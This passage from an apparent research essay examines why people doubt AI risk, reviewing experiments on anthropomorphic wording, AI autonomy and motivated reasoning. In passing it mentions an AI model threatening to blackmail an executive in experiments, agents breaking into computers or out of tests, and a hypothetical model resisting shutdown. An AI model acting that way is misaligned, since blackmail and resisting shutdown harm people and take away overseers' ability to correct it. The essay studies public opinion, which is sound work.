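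The last step is the least convincing, because people attribute minds to dogs and neighbours without expecting them to seize power. Old stories are also weak evidence about current fears. Someone who worries about AI after reading that agents broke into a company's computers has a reason unrelated to the golem legend. When Berent wrote, Siri could not list restaurants other than McDonald's, and she used such failures to argue that there was no sign of a coming takeover. That argument is much weaker now, but her account of human psychology doesn't depend on it.

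Both theories also have trouble explaining why some Americans support a pause and others oppose it. If everyone shares the same intuitions, people must differ in something else, such as how strong their intuitions are, what they know, or whom they trust.

### Which parts have researchers tested on AI?

In their review *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), Laakasuo and colleagues report that a wide body of research supports the idea that people see some mind in machines, including AI systems. They also cite studies in which people felt sympathy for a robot that someone kicked. But they present no new data and report no experiment on whether classifying AI as a tool makes people overlook its risks.

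Tests of intuitive dualism have mostly concerned human minds. The Cognitive Science Society's *How to tell a dualist?* describes a test that asks people to imagine a replica of someone's body, and then to imagine that the person continues to exist after death. People thought the person's thoughts were less likely to appear in the replica, but not less likely to persist in the afterlife. This suggests that they regard thoughts as separate from the body, but it doesn't show that they fear machines that think.

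Northeastern University's *Research shows idea that mind and body are separate is natural* (2022) reports that Berent and Rachel Theodore found autistic people more likely to see mind and body as one. If dualism causes fear of an AI takeover, autistic people should fear a takeover less than non-autistic people who know as much about AI and have similar views on technology. An inexpensive survey could test this.

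### Does it matter whether a text calls AI a thinker or a tool?

If people's beliefs about AI depend on how much agency they attribute to it, calling a system a thinker rather than a tool should make it seem harder to control. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Americans with no background in computer science. The researchers collected 900 responses between January and May 2026 and kept the 815 from people who correctly answered at least seven of nine questions about what they had read.

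Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading excerpts from three articles, seven or eight pages in all. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five sets of articles. Two sets explained language models with the same content but different wording. Where the human-like version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Two more sets did the same for recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products, and the fifth set warned of catastrophe.

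To write the plain versions, the researchers replaced verbs like "thinks" with ones like "processes", and changed sentences in which the AI acted to ones in which people used it. Because the plain wording presents AI as a tool, the comparison tests both hypotheses at once.

The table shows how the average answer changed after reading, on five-point scales.

| Articles | People | Humans may lose control | Testing makes AI safe | AI is good for society |
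|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 | −0.29 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Language models, plain wording | 162 | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 | −0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 190 | −0.69 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Warning of catastrophe | 97 | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

Hou and colleagues judged the results with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data would be if the wording had an effect and if it had none. They treated a factor above 3 as moderate evidence, above 10 as strong evidence, and between one third and 3 as inconclusive.

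For beliefs about losing control, the data were 7.14 times as probable if the wording made no difference as if it made one (a Bayes factor of 7.14). A reader who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now give "no effect" a probability of about 88%. The Bayes factor for no effect was 7.96 for beliefs about safety testing and 8.21 for AI's impact on society. The evidence favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive for the other, whether AI will match human teachers.

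A small effect could still exist. The calculation assumed that if wording matters, its effect would typically be around half a point, so it could barely distinguish an effect of a tenth of a point from none. The published averages imply that human-like wording raised belief in a loss of control by about 0.03 points, with a margin of error of roughly 0.1. For the articles on language models alone, the factor was 1.94 in favour of no effect, which is inconclusive. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that repeated exposure over months might have more effect than one sitting.

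This experiment provides little evidence that phrases such as "the model thinks" mislead the public, as their critics often assume. It is weaker evidence about how people attribute agency. Heider and Simmel's students saw agents because of how the shapes moved, though no one had described the shapes as people. If AI's behaviour prompts the same response, changing a few verbs would make little difference. About 89% of the participants in this experiment had already used a chatbot, and they had probably read many times that AI "thinks" or "decides".

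### What the warning changed

The warning had a much clearer effect. It combined parts of the Center for AI Safety's overview of catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's report on experiments in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. After reading it, people had a worse opinion of AI's impact on society and less confidence in safety testing, with Bayes factors in favour of a change of 147,324 and 36.87 respectively.

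For beliefs about losing control, the factor was 0.68, which Hou and colleagues class as inconclusive. But this figure probably understates the effect, because they asked different questions before and after the reading. The earlier questions were easy to agree with, such as whether AI can influence people's opinions. The later ones included whether humans may no longer be able to turn off advanced AI. Agreement fell in all five groups, probably because the later claims were stronger, and the factor only measures the evidence that the fall among readers of the warning differed from zero.

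Comparing the groups gives a better estimate. Agreement fell by 0.14 points among people who read the warning, about 0.35 among those who read about language models and about 0.72 among those who read about recommendation systems. By this measure, the warning raised belief in a loss of control by about 0.2 points compared with the articles on language models and about 0.6 compared with those on recommendation systems. The published results suggest that neither gap is likely to be due to chance, though the smaller one is less certain. The reading test removed 19% of those who read the plain text on language models but only 3% of those who read the warning, so the groups may differ slightly in other ways.

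The articles on language models were not warnings, but they left readers about 0.4 points more inclined to expect a loss of control than the articles on film and shopping recommendation systems did. One likely reason is that the language model articles said that nobody fully understands how these models work. This is close to the correction that people who blame opposition on misperception have in mind, and it seems to have changed beliefs in the direction they expect. However, a later question was whether AI may act in ways nobody fully understands, so some readers may only have been repeating what they had just read. The articles on recommendation systems may also have reassured people, which can't be ruled out without a group that read nothing about AI.

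Hou and colleagues did not ask about any policy. Their warning could increase support for one safety policy and reduce it for another, because someone who loses confidence in safety testing may see more need for a pause but less point in making companies test their models.

The study also tested whether reading changed how people write about AI by having participants describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot. People used more human-like language after reading the warning. The paper calls the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor it reports, 2.671, is below its own threshold for even moderate evidence.

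### Does an autonomous AI seem more threatening?

Changing what an AI can do has more effect than changing the verbs used to describe it. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with a total of 2,702 Americans. Participants read about Corion, an invented office assistant that does calculations and looks up information. Some read about an autonomous Corion, which turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room and decided to read about wind and heat instead of doing maths. Others read that Corion could never turn itself on and stayed off until someone needed a calculation.

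The researchers varied sentience, the capacity to sense and feel, in the same way. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure when the breeze came in, while the other version felt nothing. Participants then rated how harmful AI in general might be to people and said whether they supported bans on advanced AI developments, including sentient AI and AI-enhanced humans.

| Experiment | People | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm | Effect of autonomy on support for bans | Effect of sentience on perceived harm | Effect of sentience on support for bans |
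|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Higher | No clear change | – | – |
| 2 | 256 | – | – | Higher | Higher |
| 3 | 741 | Higher | No clear change | No clear change | Lower |
| 4 | 1,451 | Higher | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

Autonomy made AI seem more harmful in all three experiments that varied it, by about half a point on a seven-point scale in the first. Sentience did so in only one of three. This fits the distinction between agency and experience, because a machine that sets its own goals is more obviously dangerous than one that has feelings.

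The largest experiment provides weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the effect of autonomy was small and only just statistically significant. An attention check also removed 114 people from the group that read about a Corion with neither capacity, compared with 9 to 22 from each of the other groups, so the remaining participants may have differed between groups in more than what they had read.

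Pauketat and colleagues found no clear effect of autonomy on support for bans, but their experiments could easily have missed one. In Experiment 1, autonomy raised perceived harm by 0.28 standard deviations. Perceived harm and support for bans had a correlation of 0.51, so even if that correlation were entirely causal, support would have risen by only about 0.14 standard deviations. It rose by 0.12, which could be due to chance in a sample of 254. In Experiment 4, the same calculation gives a rise of about 0.06, and detecting it reliably would take thousands more participants. Pauketat and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which describing robots as autonomous raised support for halting robotics research.

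People's ratings closely followed the descriptions they read, which neither hypothesis predicts. They rated Corion's autonomy at about 12 out of 100 when they read that it had none, and at about 75 when they read that it was autonomous. People who can't help seeing agency should have rated the inert Corion higher, and people who see every machine as a lifeless tool should have rated the autonomous one lower. But Corion was imaginary, and participants may have just repeated what they had read. They may rely more on intuition when judging a real chatbot, whose abilities experts dispute.

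### Is the bias deep-seated?

A bias is deep-seated if it appears early in life, exists across cultures and persists after someone explains it. People's general habit of attributing agency meets these criteria much better than its proposed influence on their beliefs about AI.

#### Early onset

Children distinguish agents from objects very early. In an interview with Nautilus magazine, Berent explains that infants expect a ball to move only when something hits it, but see that a hand moves by itself. But Laakasuo and colleagues cite studies in which preschool children attributed goals to icebergs and rocks as well as tigers.

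These findings concern the general habit of attributing agency, which begins in infancy. People form opinions about whether developers can switch off their AI much later, from news, films, schooling and their own experience with computers. The habit's early start therefore doesn't make those opinions hard to change.

#### Presence across cultures

Cross-cultural evidence contradicts the claim that intuitive dualism is everyone's default, though Berent writes that extensive testing has found it in all kinds of societies. Barrett et al. (2021) asked people in six populations, including non-Western ones, what continues after death, and most answers were not dualist. They accept that people think about others both as agents and as physical objects, but argue that this allows people to imagine minds without bodies and does not compel them to.

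Laakasuo and colleagues treat anthropomorphism as universal but say they did not examine how it varies between cultures. It could be universal even though attitudes to AI differ between countries, because people may see equal agency in AI but disagree about whether it is friendly. Hou and colleagues and Pauketat and colleagues studied only people in the United States, so their results may not hold elsewhere.

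#### Resistance to explanation

For anyone hoping to correct misperceptions, the most important feature of the tendency to see agency is its resistance to explanation. Laakasuo and colleagues report that even scientists with doctorates sometimes explain nature in terms of purposes, so years of training do not remove the intuition. But a physicist who briefly feels that rain falls in order to water plants doesn't use that idea in her work. Similarly, people who shout at a printer can still tell a pollster that printers don't have goals. Questions about AI safety policy call for a considered opinion, which an explanation can change even if the intuition remains.

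The Corion experiments suggest that explanation weakens the intuition. When the text said whether Corion had feelings but not whether it was autonomous, participants rated the sentient version about 37 points more autonomous than the version without feelings. When the text also said whether Corion was autonomous, the difference shrank to roughly a quarter of that. Participants seem to have relied on intuition mainly where they lacked information, as Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's theory would predict.

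Laakasuo and colleagues want schools to teach how AI works, and think that people could in time develop a new category for machines that act. Their view is in tension with the idea that the bias is too deep to correct. AI experts know far more about how AI works than schools could teach, and they still disagree about whether future AI systems will be tools, so their disagreement can't come only from a lack of technical knowledge.

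A direct test would measure how strongly people attribute agency to everyday things, such as cars or the weather, then teach a random half of them why developers can't always predict what a language model will do. If the people who do this most learned the facts but kept their old view of whether AI can be controlled, the tendency would be an obstacle to correction. If they changed their minds as much as everyone else, campaigners would have little reason to worry about it. The test would also need to ask about a pause and mandatory testing, which neither Hou and colleagues nor Pauketat and colleagues did.

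## Is doubt about AI risk motivated reasoning?

Some people probably doubt AI risk because they would prefer it not to exist, but nobody has measured how many. Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants rather than the one the evidence best supports. If it causes most opposition to AI safety policy, explaining how AI works will do little to reduce that opposition, because opponents will look for a flaw in the explanation. So far, there is much better evidence of motivated reasoning about caffeine and climate change than about AI.

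### How motivated reasoning works

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguishes people who want an accurate answer from people who want a particular one. The second group can't simply believe what they like. In Kunda's account, they reason as follows:

1. They search their memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want.
2. They combine these into a justification that would convince a neutral observer.
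3. If they succeed, they accept the conclusion and feel objective, because they don't notice how selective their search was.
4. If they fail, they accept the unwelcome answer.

An investor who hopes people can always switch AI off might remember every silly chatbot mistake and overlook reports of agents breaking out of tests. He would feel he had considered the evidence, and everything he remembered might be true.

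Kunda tested this in 1987 with an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the risk as serious. Men showed no such difference. Heavy consumers of both sexes had presumably heard the same things about caffeine, so if earlier beliefs had caused the doubt, the men who consumed a lot should have doubted the article too.

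In a later experiment, Kunda and a colleague gave people a detailed description of a study linking caffeine to the progress of a disease. Readers with a reason to dislike the result listed fewer strengths in the study's methods and rated the methods less sound. But they still rated the study's strong parts above its weak ones.

A person can't easily defend the belief that chatbots look up answers in a database once an engineer has explained how they work. Whether people will be able to switch off the AI systems of 2035 is much less certain, and there are respectable arguments for either answer. Motivated reasoning should therefore help people hold on to the view that AI is a tool they can switch off more than it helps them hold on to plain factual errors.

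### Denying a problem because of its remedy

Solution aversion is a form of motivated reasoning in which people deny a problem because they dislike the proposed remedy. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, suggested that it partly explains why Republicans are more sceptical of environmental science than Democrats.

Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes the main experiment, in which participants read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century and then evaluated a policy to deal with it. Some read about a carbon tax or another form of government regulation, while others read about a free-market approach, such as new green technology. Only 22% of Republicans who read about regulation believed that temperatures would rise by at least 3.2 degrees, compared with 55% of those who read about the free market.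 The type of policy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

Solution aversion isn't confined to conservatives. In another experiment, when the proposed remedy for violent break-ins was looser gun laws, people who favoured gun control played down how often break-ins happen.

The experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants each, according to Duke University. If the climate experiment had 60 Republicans, split equally between the two remedies, the margin of error on the 33-point gap would be about 23 points, so the true effect could be as small as 10 points.

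Readers might also doubt a forecast because they distrust its source, even if they have no wish for it to be false. If a text recommends a carbon tax, readers can guess who wrote it. A Republican who thinks that left-wing activists exaggerate climate change may then trust the text's temperature forecast less, just as a shopper may doubt a health claim that comes from a vitamin company. To rule this out, a researcher would have to present the forecast and the remedy as the work of different people.

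If solution aversion affects beliefs about AI, some survey results arise because people's views on policy shape their beliefs about risk. Bullock and colleagues found that Americans who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of banning its advanced forms. Fear may lead to support, but people who dislike bans may also play down the risk. Research on climate change has the same problem. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that belief in climate change explained roughly 40% of the variation in support for a climate policy among Republicans, and 15% among Democrats. They point out that opposition to the policies might reduce belief, rather than the reverse.

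### The charge against sceptics

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021) catalogues reasons why people doubt AI risk. He compares AI researchers and executives with tobacco companies that called cigarettes safe and oil companies that denied climate change. Their careers, funding and share options depend on developing AI without obstruction, so they find it hard to accept that their product may be dangerous and may need regulation. He adds that people tend to think they are less at risk than others and to interpret information as confirming what they already believe. He also cites the risk researcher Seth Baum, who suggests that a machine cleverer than any human would threaten people's sense of self-worth, so some may reject the idea even if it is true.

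However, four of the six types of sceptic he describes lack relevant knowledge: people outside the field, AI researchers who have never studied safety, people who haven't read the literature, and people who know only its weaker arguments. The fifth type is professional sceptics, such as members of sceptics' societies, and only the sixth has a conflict of interest.

Yampolskiy also sorts the objections into groups, which Field later used to categorise the statements in the survey of AI experts. He lists "AI can be just a tool" and "we can always just turn it off" among 13 technical objections, and puts objections he considers biased in a separate group. So although he is a severe critic of the sceptics, he treats the tool view as an argument that needs an answer.

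*The difficult psychology of existential risk*, published by the campaign group PauseAI, puts more weight on fear. It argues that people avoid thinking about their own death and assume that life will go on as normal, even during disasters. The idea of extinction also clashes with comfortable beliefs, such as that technology serves us, competent people are in charge and our children will grow old. People then look for a less frightening explanation of the warnings, such as that the scientists want attention or belong to a cult.

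Several of these tendencies aren't motives. Someone who judges danger by past experience will underestimate the risk of a disaster that has never happened, whatever they want to be true. A developer may become too confident in a system simply because she uses it every day without trouble. Removing a person's financial stake in AI would not correct either mistake.

#### How good is the evidence?

The claim that sceptics' doubts are motivated reasoning rests mostly on analogy and anecdote. The best anecdote comes from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who took years to accept warnings about it. PauseAI quotes him as saying that it is hard for a person's ego to accept that decades of work might be dangerous, and that "I didn't want to think too much about it". His admission deserves some weight, but he was explaining his old views after he had rejected them, and people are often unsure why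 they once believed something. AI also became far more capable in those years, which gave him a good reason to change his mind.

Other anecdotes concern what people say rather than what they believe. The AI researcher Jeff Clune recalled that admitting to worry was "almost dangerous from a career perspective". Yampolskiy reports that senior researchers contacted the people who wrote a paper on deliberately malicious AI because they feared for the funding of AI research. These stories suggest that career concerns can keep people quiet. A researcher who is privately worried but says nothing has not deceived herself, and explaining AI risk to her would not change what she believes.

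The theory of denial is also hard to disprove in the form that campaigners use. They treat laughing at the idea of extinction as denial, and calm argument against it as a clever form of self-protection. Anyone could make the same diagnosis of an opponent on any subject.

A motive doesn't make a belief false. An engineer whose bonus depends on a bridge opening on time has a motive to believe the bridge is safe, and it may well be safe. An inspector would find out by examining the steel.

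### The same charge against people who worry

People can also have motives for believing that AI is dangerous. A programmer who comes to believe that AI might end humanity may find it flattering to think that people with her skills could save it. The belief can also give her technical work more meaning than it would have if it only helped to sell advertisements. Someone who works for a safety organisation, has friends in the field and has warned the public for years has a lot to lose by concluding that the danger is small.

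Companies may also gain from fear of AI. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies draw attention to possible future risks as a defence against regulation. Another writer compares people who deny AI risk to the tobacco industry, but Kayser-Bril contrasts that industry with AI companies. Cigarette companies met in 1953 to plan their response to unfavourable research, and sowed doubt about the dangers of smoking, whereas AI companies, he says, fill the debate with warnings about future dangers. PauseAI replies that the companies said almost nothing about AI risk until May 2023, and that most businesses don't benefit when people fear their products.

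Temperament may also play a part. *New Zealanders respond to strict regulation of artificial intelligence* reports on a national survey with around 48,000 responses, in which support for strict AI regulation was higher among people who scored higher on neuroticism (a tendency to feel anxious), agreeableness, and honesty and humility. Calling supporters nervous or opponents selfish on the basis of these results would not address whether a pause is a good idea.

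In Discover Magazine's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan writes that motivated reasoning affects careful thought as well as gut reactions, and that some studies have found it among expert scientists. He argues that learning this should make people humble, unless their own motivated reasoning leads them to notice it only in those who disagree with them.

### Why unequal reactions do not prove a motive

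People with different beliefs can react differently to the same evidence even if all of them want only the truth. Suppose a study reports that a certain AI model tries to avoid being switched off. Before reading it, a sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that the model does this, and a worried reader thinks there is a 60% chance. Both give the study an 80% chance of being sound. A sound study always gets the right answer, while a flawed one has a 50% chance of reporting that the model tries to avoid being switched off, whether or not it does.

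For the sceptic, the chance that the study is sound and reports resistance is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The chance that it is flawed and reports resistance is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. After seeing the report, the sceptic should therefore put the probability that the study is sound at 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or 44%. The same method, Bayes' rule, gives the other numbers in the table.

| | Sceptic, before | Sceptic, after | Worried reader, before | Worried reader, after |
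|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model resists being switched off | 10% | 50% | 60% | 93% |
| The study is sound | 80% | 44% | 80% | 83% |

The sceptic now thinks much less of the study than the worried reader does, because its result conflicted with what he already believed. Most people would doubt a thermometer that showed 35°C in a snowstorm for the same reason. He had no preference for either conclusion, and he revised his view of the model by 40 points, more than the worried reader did. An observer might still accuse him of attacking the evidence because he dislikes the conclusion.

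This problem affects a famous experiment that Kunda describes. In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty one study that found it deterred crime and another that found it didn't. People were more critical of the methods in the study that contradicted them, and afterwards the two sides were further apart. Kunda accepts that the unwelcome study may have seemed less plausible to them because of their prior beliefs. She thinks this can't explain all such results, because the few researchers who tried to rule out that explanation, as she did with caffeine, found similar effects.

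The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in a 2019 review that the evidence on climate opinion can be explained equally well without motivated reasoning, if people try to be accurate but disagree about which sources are credible. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand made a similar objection in 2020 to the standard experiments on political bias. In these experiments, welcome or unwelcome news also fits or contradicts what people already believed, so researchers can't tell which difference caused their reaction.

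Doubt about AI risk can come from experience rather than motivated reasoning. Someone who has repaired computers for 20 years and has always been able to unplug them has a reason to doubt a report about an AI that resists shutdown. To show that he doubts it because he wants it to be false, a researcher would need to compare him with someone who has the same experience but nothing at stake.

### Do unwelcome facts backfire?

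A correction backfires when it makes people believe the false claim more strongly. If motivated reasoning were very powerful, this should happen often, and campaigners would have reason to keep quiet about AI risk in front of sceptics.

Corrections rarely backfire. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), the political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people. They chose issues that divide the American parties, yet none of the corrections backfired. Another study had reported that messages about the scientific consensus on climate change provoked reactance, a resentful resistance to feeling pushed, among people who questioned climate change. *Exposure to Scientific Consensus Does Not Cause Psychological Reactance* (2019) tried to replicate this result with a large national sample but did not confirm it.

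People on opposite sides of an issue usually move in the same direction when they read new information. Alexander Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that both sides tend to shift towards the information by similar amounts, so the gap between them remains. Even in the death penalty experiment, participants on both sides moved towards the conclusion of a single study after reading it, before they saw any criticism of it. They went back to defending their positions once the researchers gave them objections. This fits Kunda's view that people accept unwelcome evidence if they can't refute it.

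This suggests that a sceptic about AI risk who hears a good explanation of why an off switch might fail will probably become slightly less sceptical. The one apparent backfire in the experiment by Jungherr and colleagues was among Republicans who read about their own party's faked videos, and it could be due to chance.

The rarity of backfire rules out only the strongest form of motivated reasoning, since people can still update in the right direction by less than the evidence warrants.

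### Direct evidence on AI

#### Political party

Party loyalty could cause motivated reasoning about AI risk, since Republicans tend to dislike government regulation. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada by Sophie Borwein and colleagues. They sorted people into four groups by their beliefs about AI's effects on jobs, prices and product quality, and found that these beliefs matched people's existing political preferences. People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that would delay or stop job losses, while optimists preferred retraining and other help for workers to adapt.

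The survey didn't cover loss of control. People's beliefs may also match their party for several reasons. For example, they may believe what suits them, or supporters of different parties may just watch different news programmes.

Party differences over the importance of AI regulation look moderate. In an older AI Policy Institute (AIPI) poll of 1,053 people, 40% of Democrats, 41% of independents and 29% of Republicans called it extremely important. Including those who called it somewhat important, the shares were 80%, 75% and 68%. Battiston and colleagues also found no strong polarisation over AI.

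Solution aversion predicts that people who reject the remedy will also deny the danger. Republicans don't fit this prediction well. In the Ipsos survey of August 2025, the parties differed by at most 8 points on whether AI might put humankind's future at risk. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of October 2026, they differed by 19 points on stricter government regulation. The two polls had different samples, so the comparison is rough, but quite a few Republicans seem to oppose stricter rules without denying that AI might be dangerous.

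#### Money and careers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI (2024)*, a 2023 survey, found that AI researchers in industry and universities gave the same median probability that AI would cause human extinction, 5%. If salaries made researchers deny the danger, those in industry should have given a lower estimate. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about the benefits, with a median probability of 12.75% for an extremely good outcome, compared with 10% in universities.

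This is fairly good evidence against a large effect of working in industry. It is weaker evidence about bias in the profession as a whole, because academics who study AI also depend on it for their funding and reputation. If both groups were equally biased, their answers would still match. Medians can also match when the groups differ, since many people answer such questions with round numbers like 5%.

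Interviews with leading researchers suggest that doubt about AI risk is not simply a way to protect their salaries. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about the possibility that AI will take over AI research and improve itself at an accelerating rate. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than people at the leading companies, who have more money at stake.

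The salary explanation doesn't predict much if company researchers are given a different motive, because self-interest can then explain both alarm and calm. That motive could be that expecting explosive growth makes their employer's shares look valuable and their own work look historic. The interviews also can't represent the profession, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of those came through personal connections or recommendations.

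The public's most obvious financial interest is in keeping their jobs, and that interest would increase support for regulation. Heinrich and Witko, in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, argue that workers' attitudes to regulating AI probably reflect both self-interest and concern for society. They designed a survey experiment around information about how technology affects different kinds of work. Such an experiment concerns what people want the government to do, and workers can want protection for selfish reasons without misjudging the facts.

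A researcher could test financial motives more directly by copying the caffeine experiment. She would give a random half of her participants a small holding in a fund of AI companies, then have everyone read the same report on an AI that resisted shutdown. Random assignment would make the two groups' prior beliefs similar, so if the shareholders found the report less convincing, their financial stake could explain the difference. A few dollars might be too little to matter, though, so a null result would not rule out motivated reasoning in an executive with millions at stake.

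#### Changing the remedy

The best test of solution aversion would hold the AI risk constant and vary the remedy, but no published experiment seems to do this. Lundgren and Tallberg came close when they showed people in seven countries invented proposals for regulating AI. However, they wanted to know how beliefs about risk shape policy preferences, so they asked whether AI was an opportunity or a risk before showing anyone a proposal. The proposals therefore could not affect the answers.

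A similar survey could test for solution aversion by asking people how dangerous AI is after they read a proposed remedy. Everyone would first read the same scientist's account of how people might lose control of AI. One random group would then read a politician's proposal for government licences, and another would read the politician's proposal for compulsory private insurance with independent audits. Solution aversion would mean that people who dislike government regulation saw less danger after reading about licences than after reading about insurance. Because the remedy would come from the politician, readers would have less reason to use it to judge whether the scientist's forecast was reliable.

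The effect would probably be smaller than the 33 points in the climate experiment. If 58% of this group accepted the danger after reading about insurance and 50% did so after reading about licences, the researcher would need about 600 such people per remedy to detect the difference reliably.

Engagious found that conservatives were more receptive to particular rules than to "more regulation", which hints that the form of the remedy matters. But participants supported those rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the finding doesn't show that a more acceptable remedy makes people see more danger in AI.

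### What the three explanations predict

Ignorance, the way people attribute agency, and motivated reasoning could each explain why someone is convinced that people will always control AI, but each implies a different response to correction.

| | Ignorance | Agency attribution | Motivated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who resists most | Few people, mainly those who distrust the source or don't follow the explanation | People with a strong intuition that machines are tools, in any party | People who would lose money, status or a political argument |
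| What changes their mind | A clear explanation | Seeing an AI act by itself | A more acceptable remedy, a smaller stake, or evidence they can't explain away |
| How long the change lasts | Until they forget the facts | While they are thinking carefully | Until they find a good objection |

Ignorance and motivated reasoning differ most in what they predict about experts. If ignorance causes doubt about AI risk, experts should doubt it least, but if motivated reasoning does, experts with a stake in AI might doubt it most, because they can think of more objections. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, researchers who had thought a lot about extinction gave it a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it. This fits the idea that ignorance keeps concern low, but it doesn't settle the question, because worried people also have more reason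 to think about the subject.

Newcomers changed their estimates most at the Harvard event, which is also consistent with ignorance being the cause of doubt. But people with a strong wish to dismiss AI risk would mostly not have attended, so the result is limited as evidence against motivated reasoning.

It is often unclear why people change their minds. In Engagious' dial tests, the story of the attack on Hugging Face made catastrophic risk seem more plausible. The story may have supplied a fact that most participants lacked. It also showed machines acting without approval, which might weaken an intuition that they are tools, and it was harder to explain away than a warning from a chief executive.

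Kunda's review suggests another way to separate careless thinking from motivated thinking. In several experiments, people who expected to justify their judgements to others made fewer common errors, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence. A researcher could tell half of her participants in advance that they would have to defend their view of the off switch to a stranger. This should improve the reasoning of people who were merely careless, while people who wanted a particular answer might just prepare a better defence of it. Kunda notes, however, that these experiments didn't include anyone with such a motive.

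How long a correction lasts may be the most useful way to tell the three explanations apart, but researchers need to measure more than the belief. Coppock and colleagues found that about half the effect of a fact-check remained after two weeks, which is consistent with all three explanations. A follow-up survey on AI should also ask what people remember of the correction, and have some of them answer quickly and others slowly. If people have forgotten the correction, ignorance is enough to explain why the old belief returned. If they remember it and return to the old belief only when they have to answer quickly, intuition is the more likely cause. If they remember it, take their time and raise a new objection, they may be protecting something they want to believe, or the objection may be a good one.
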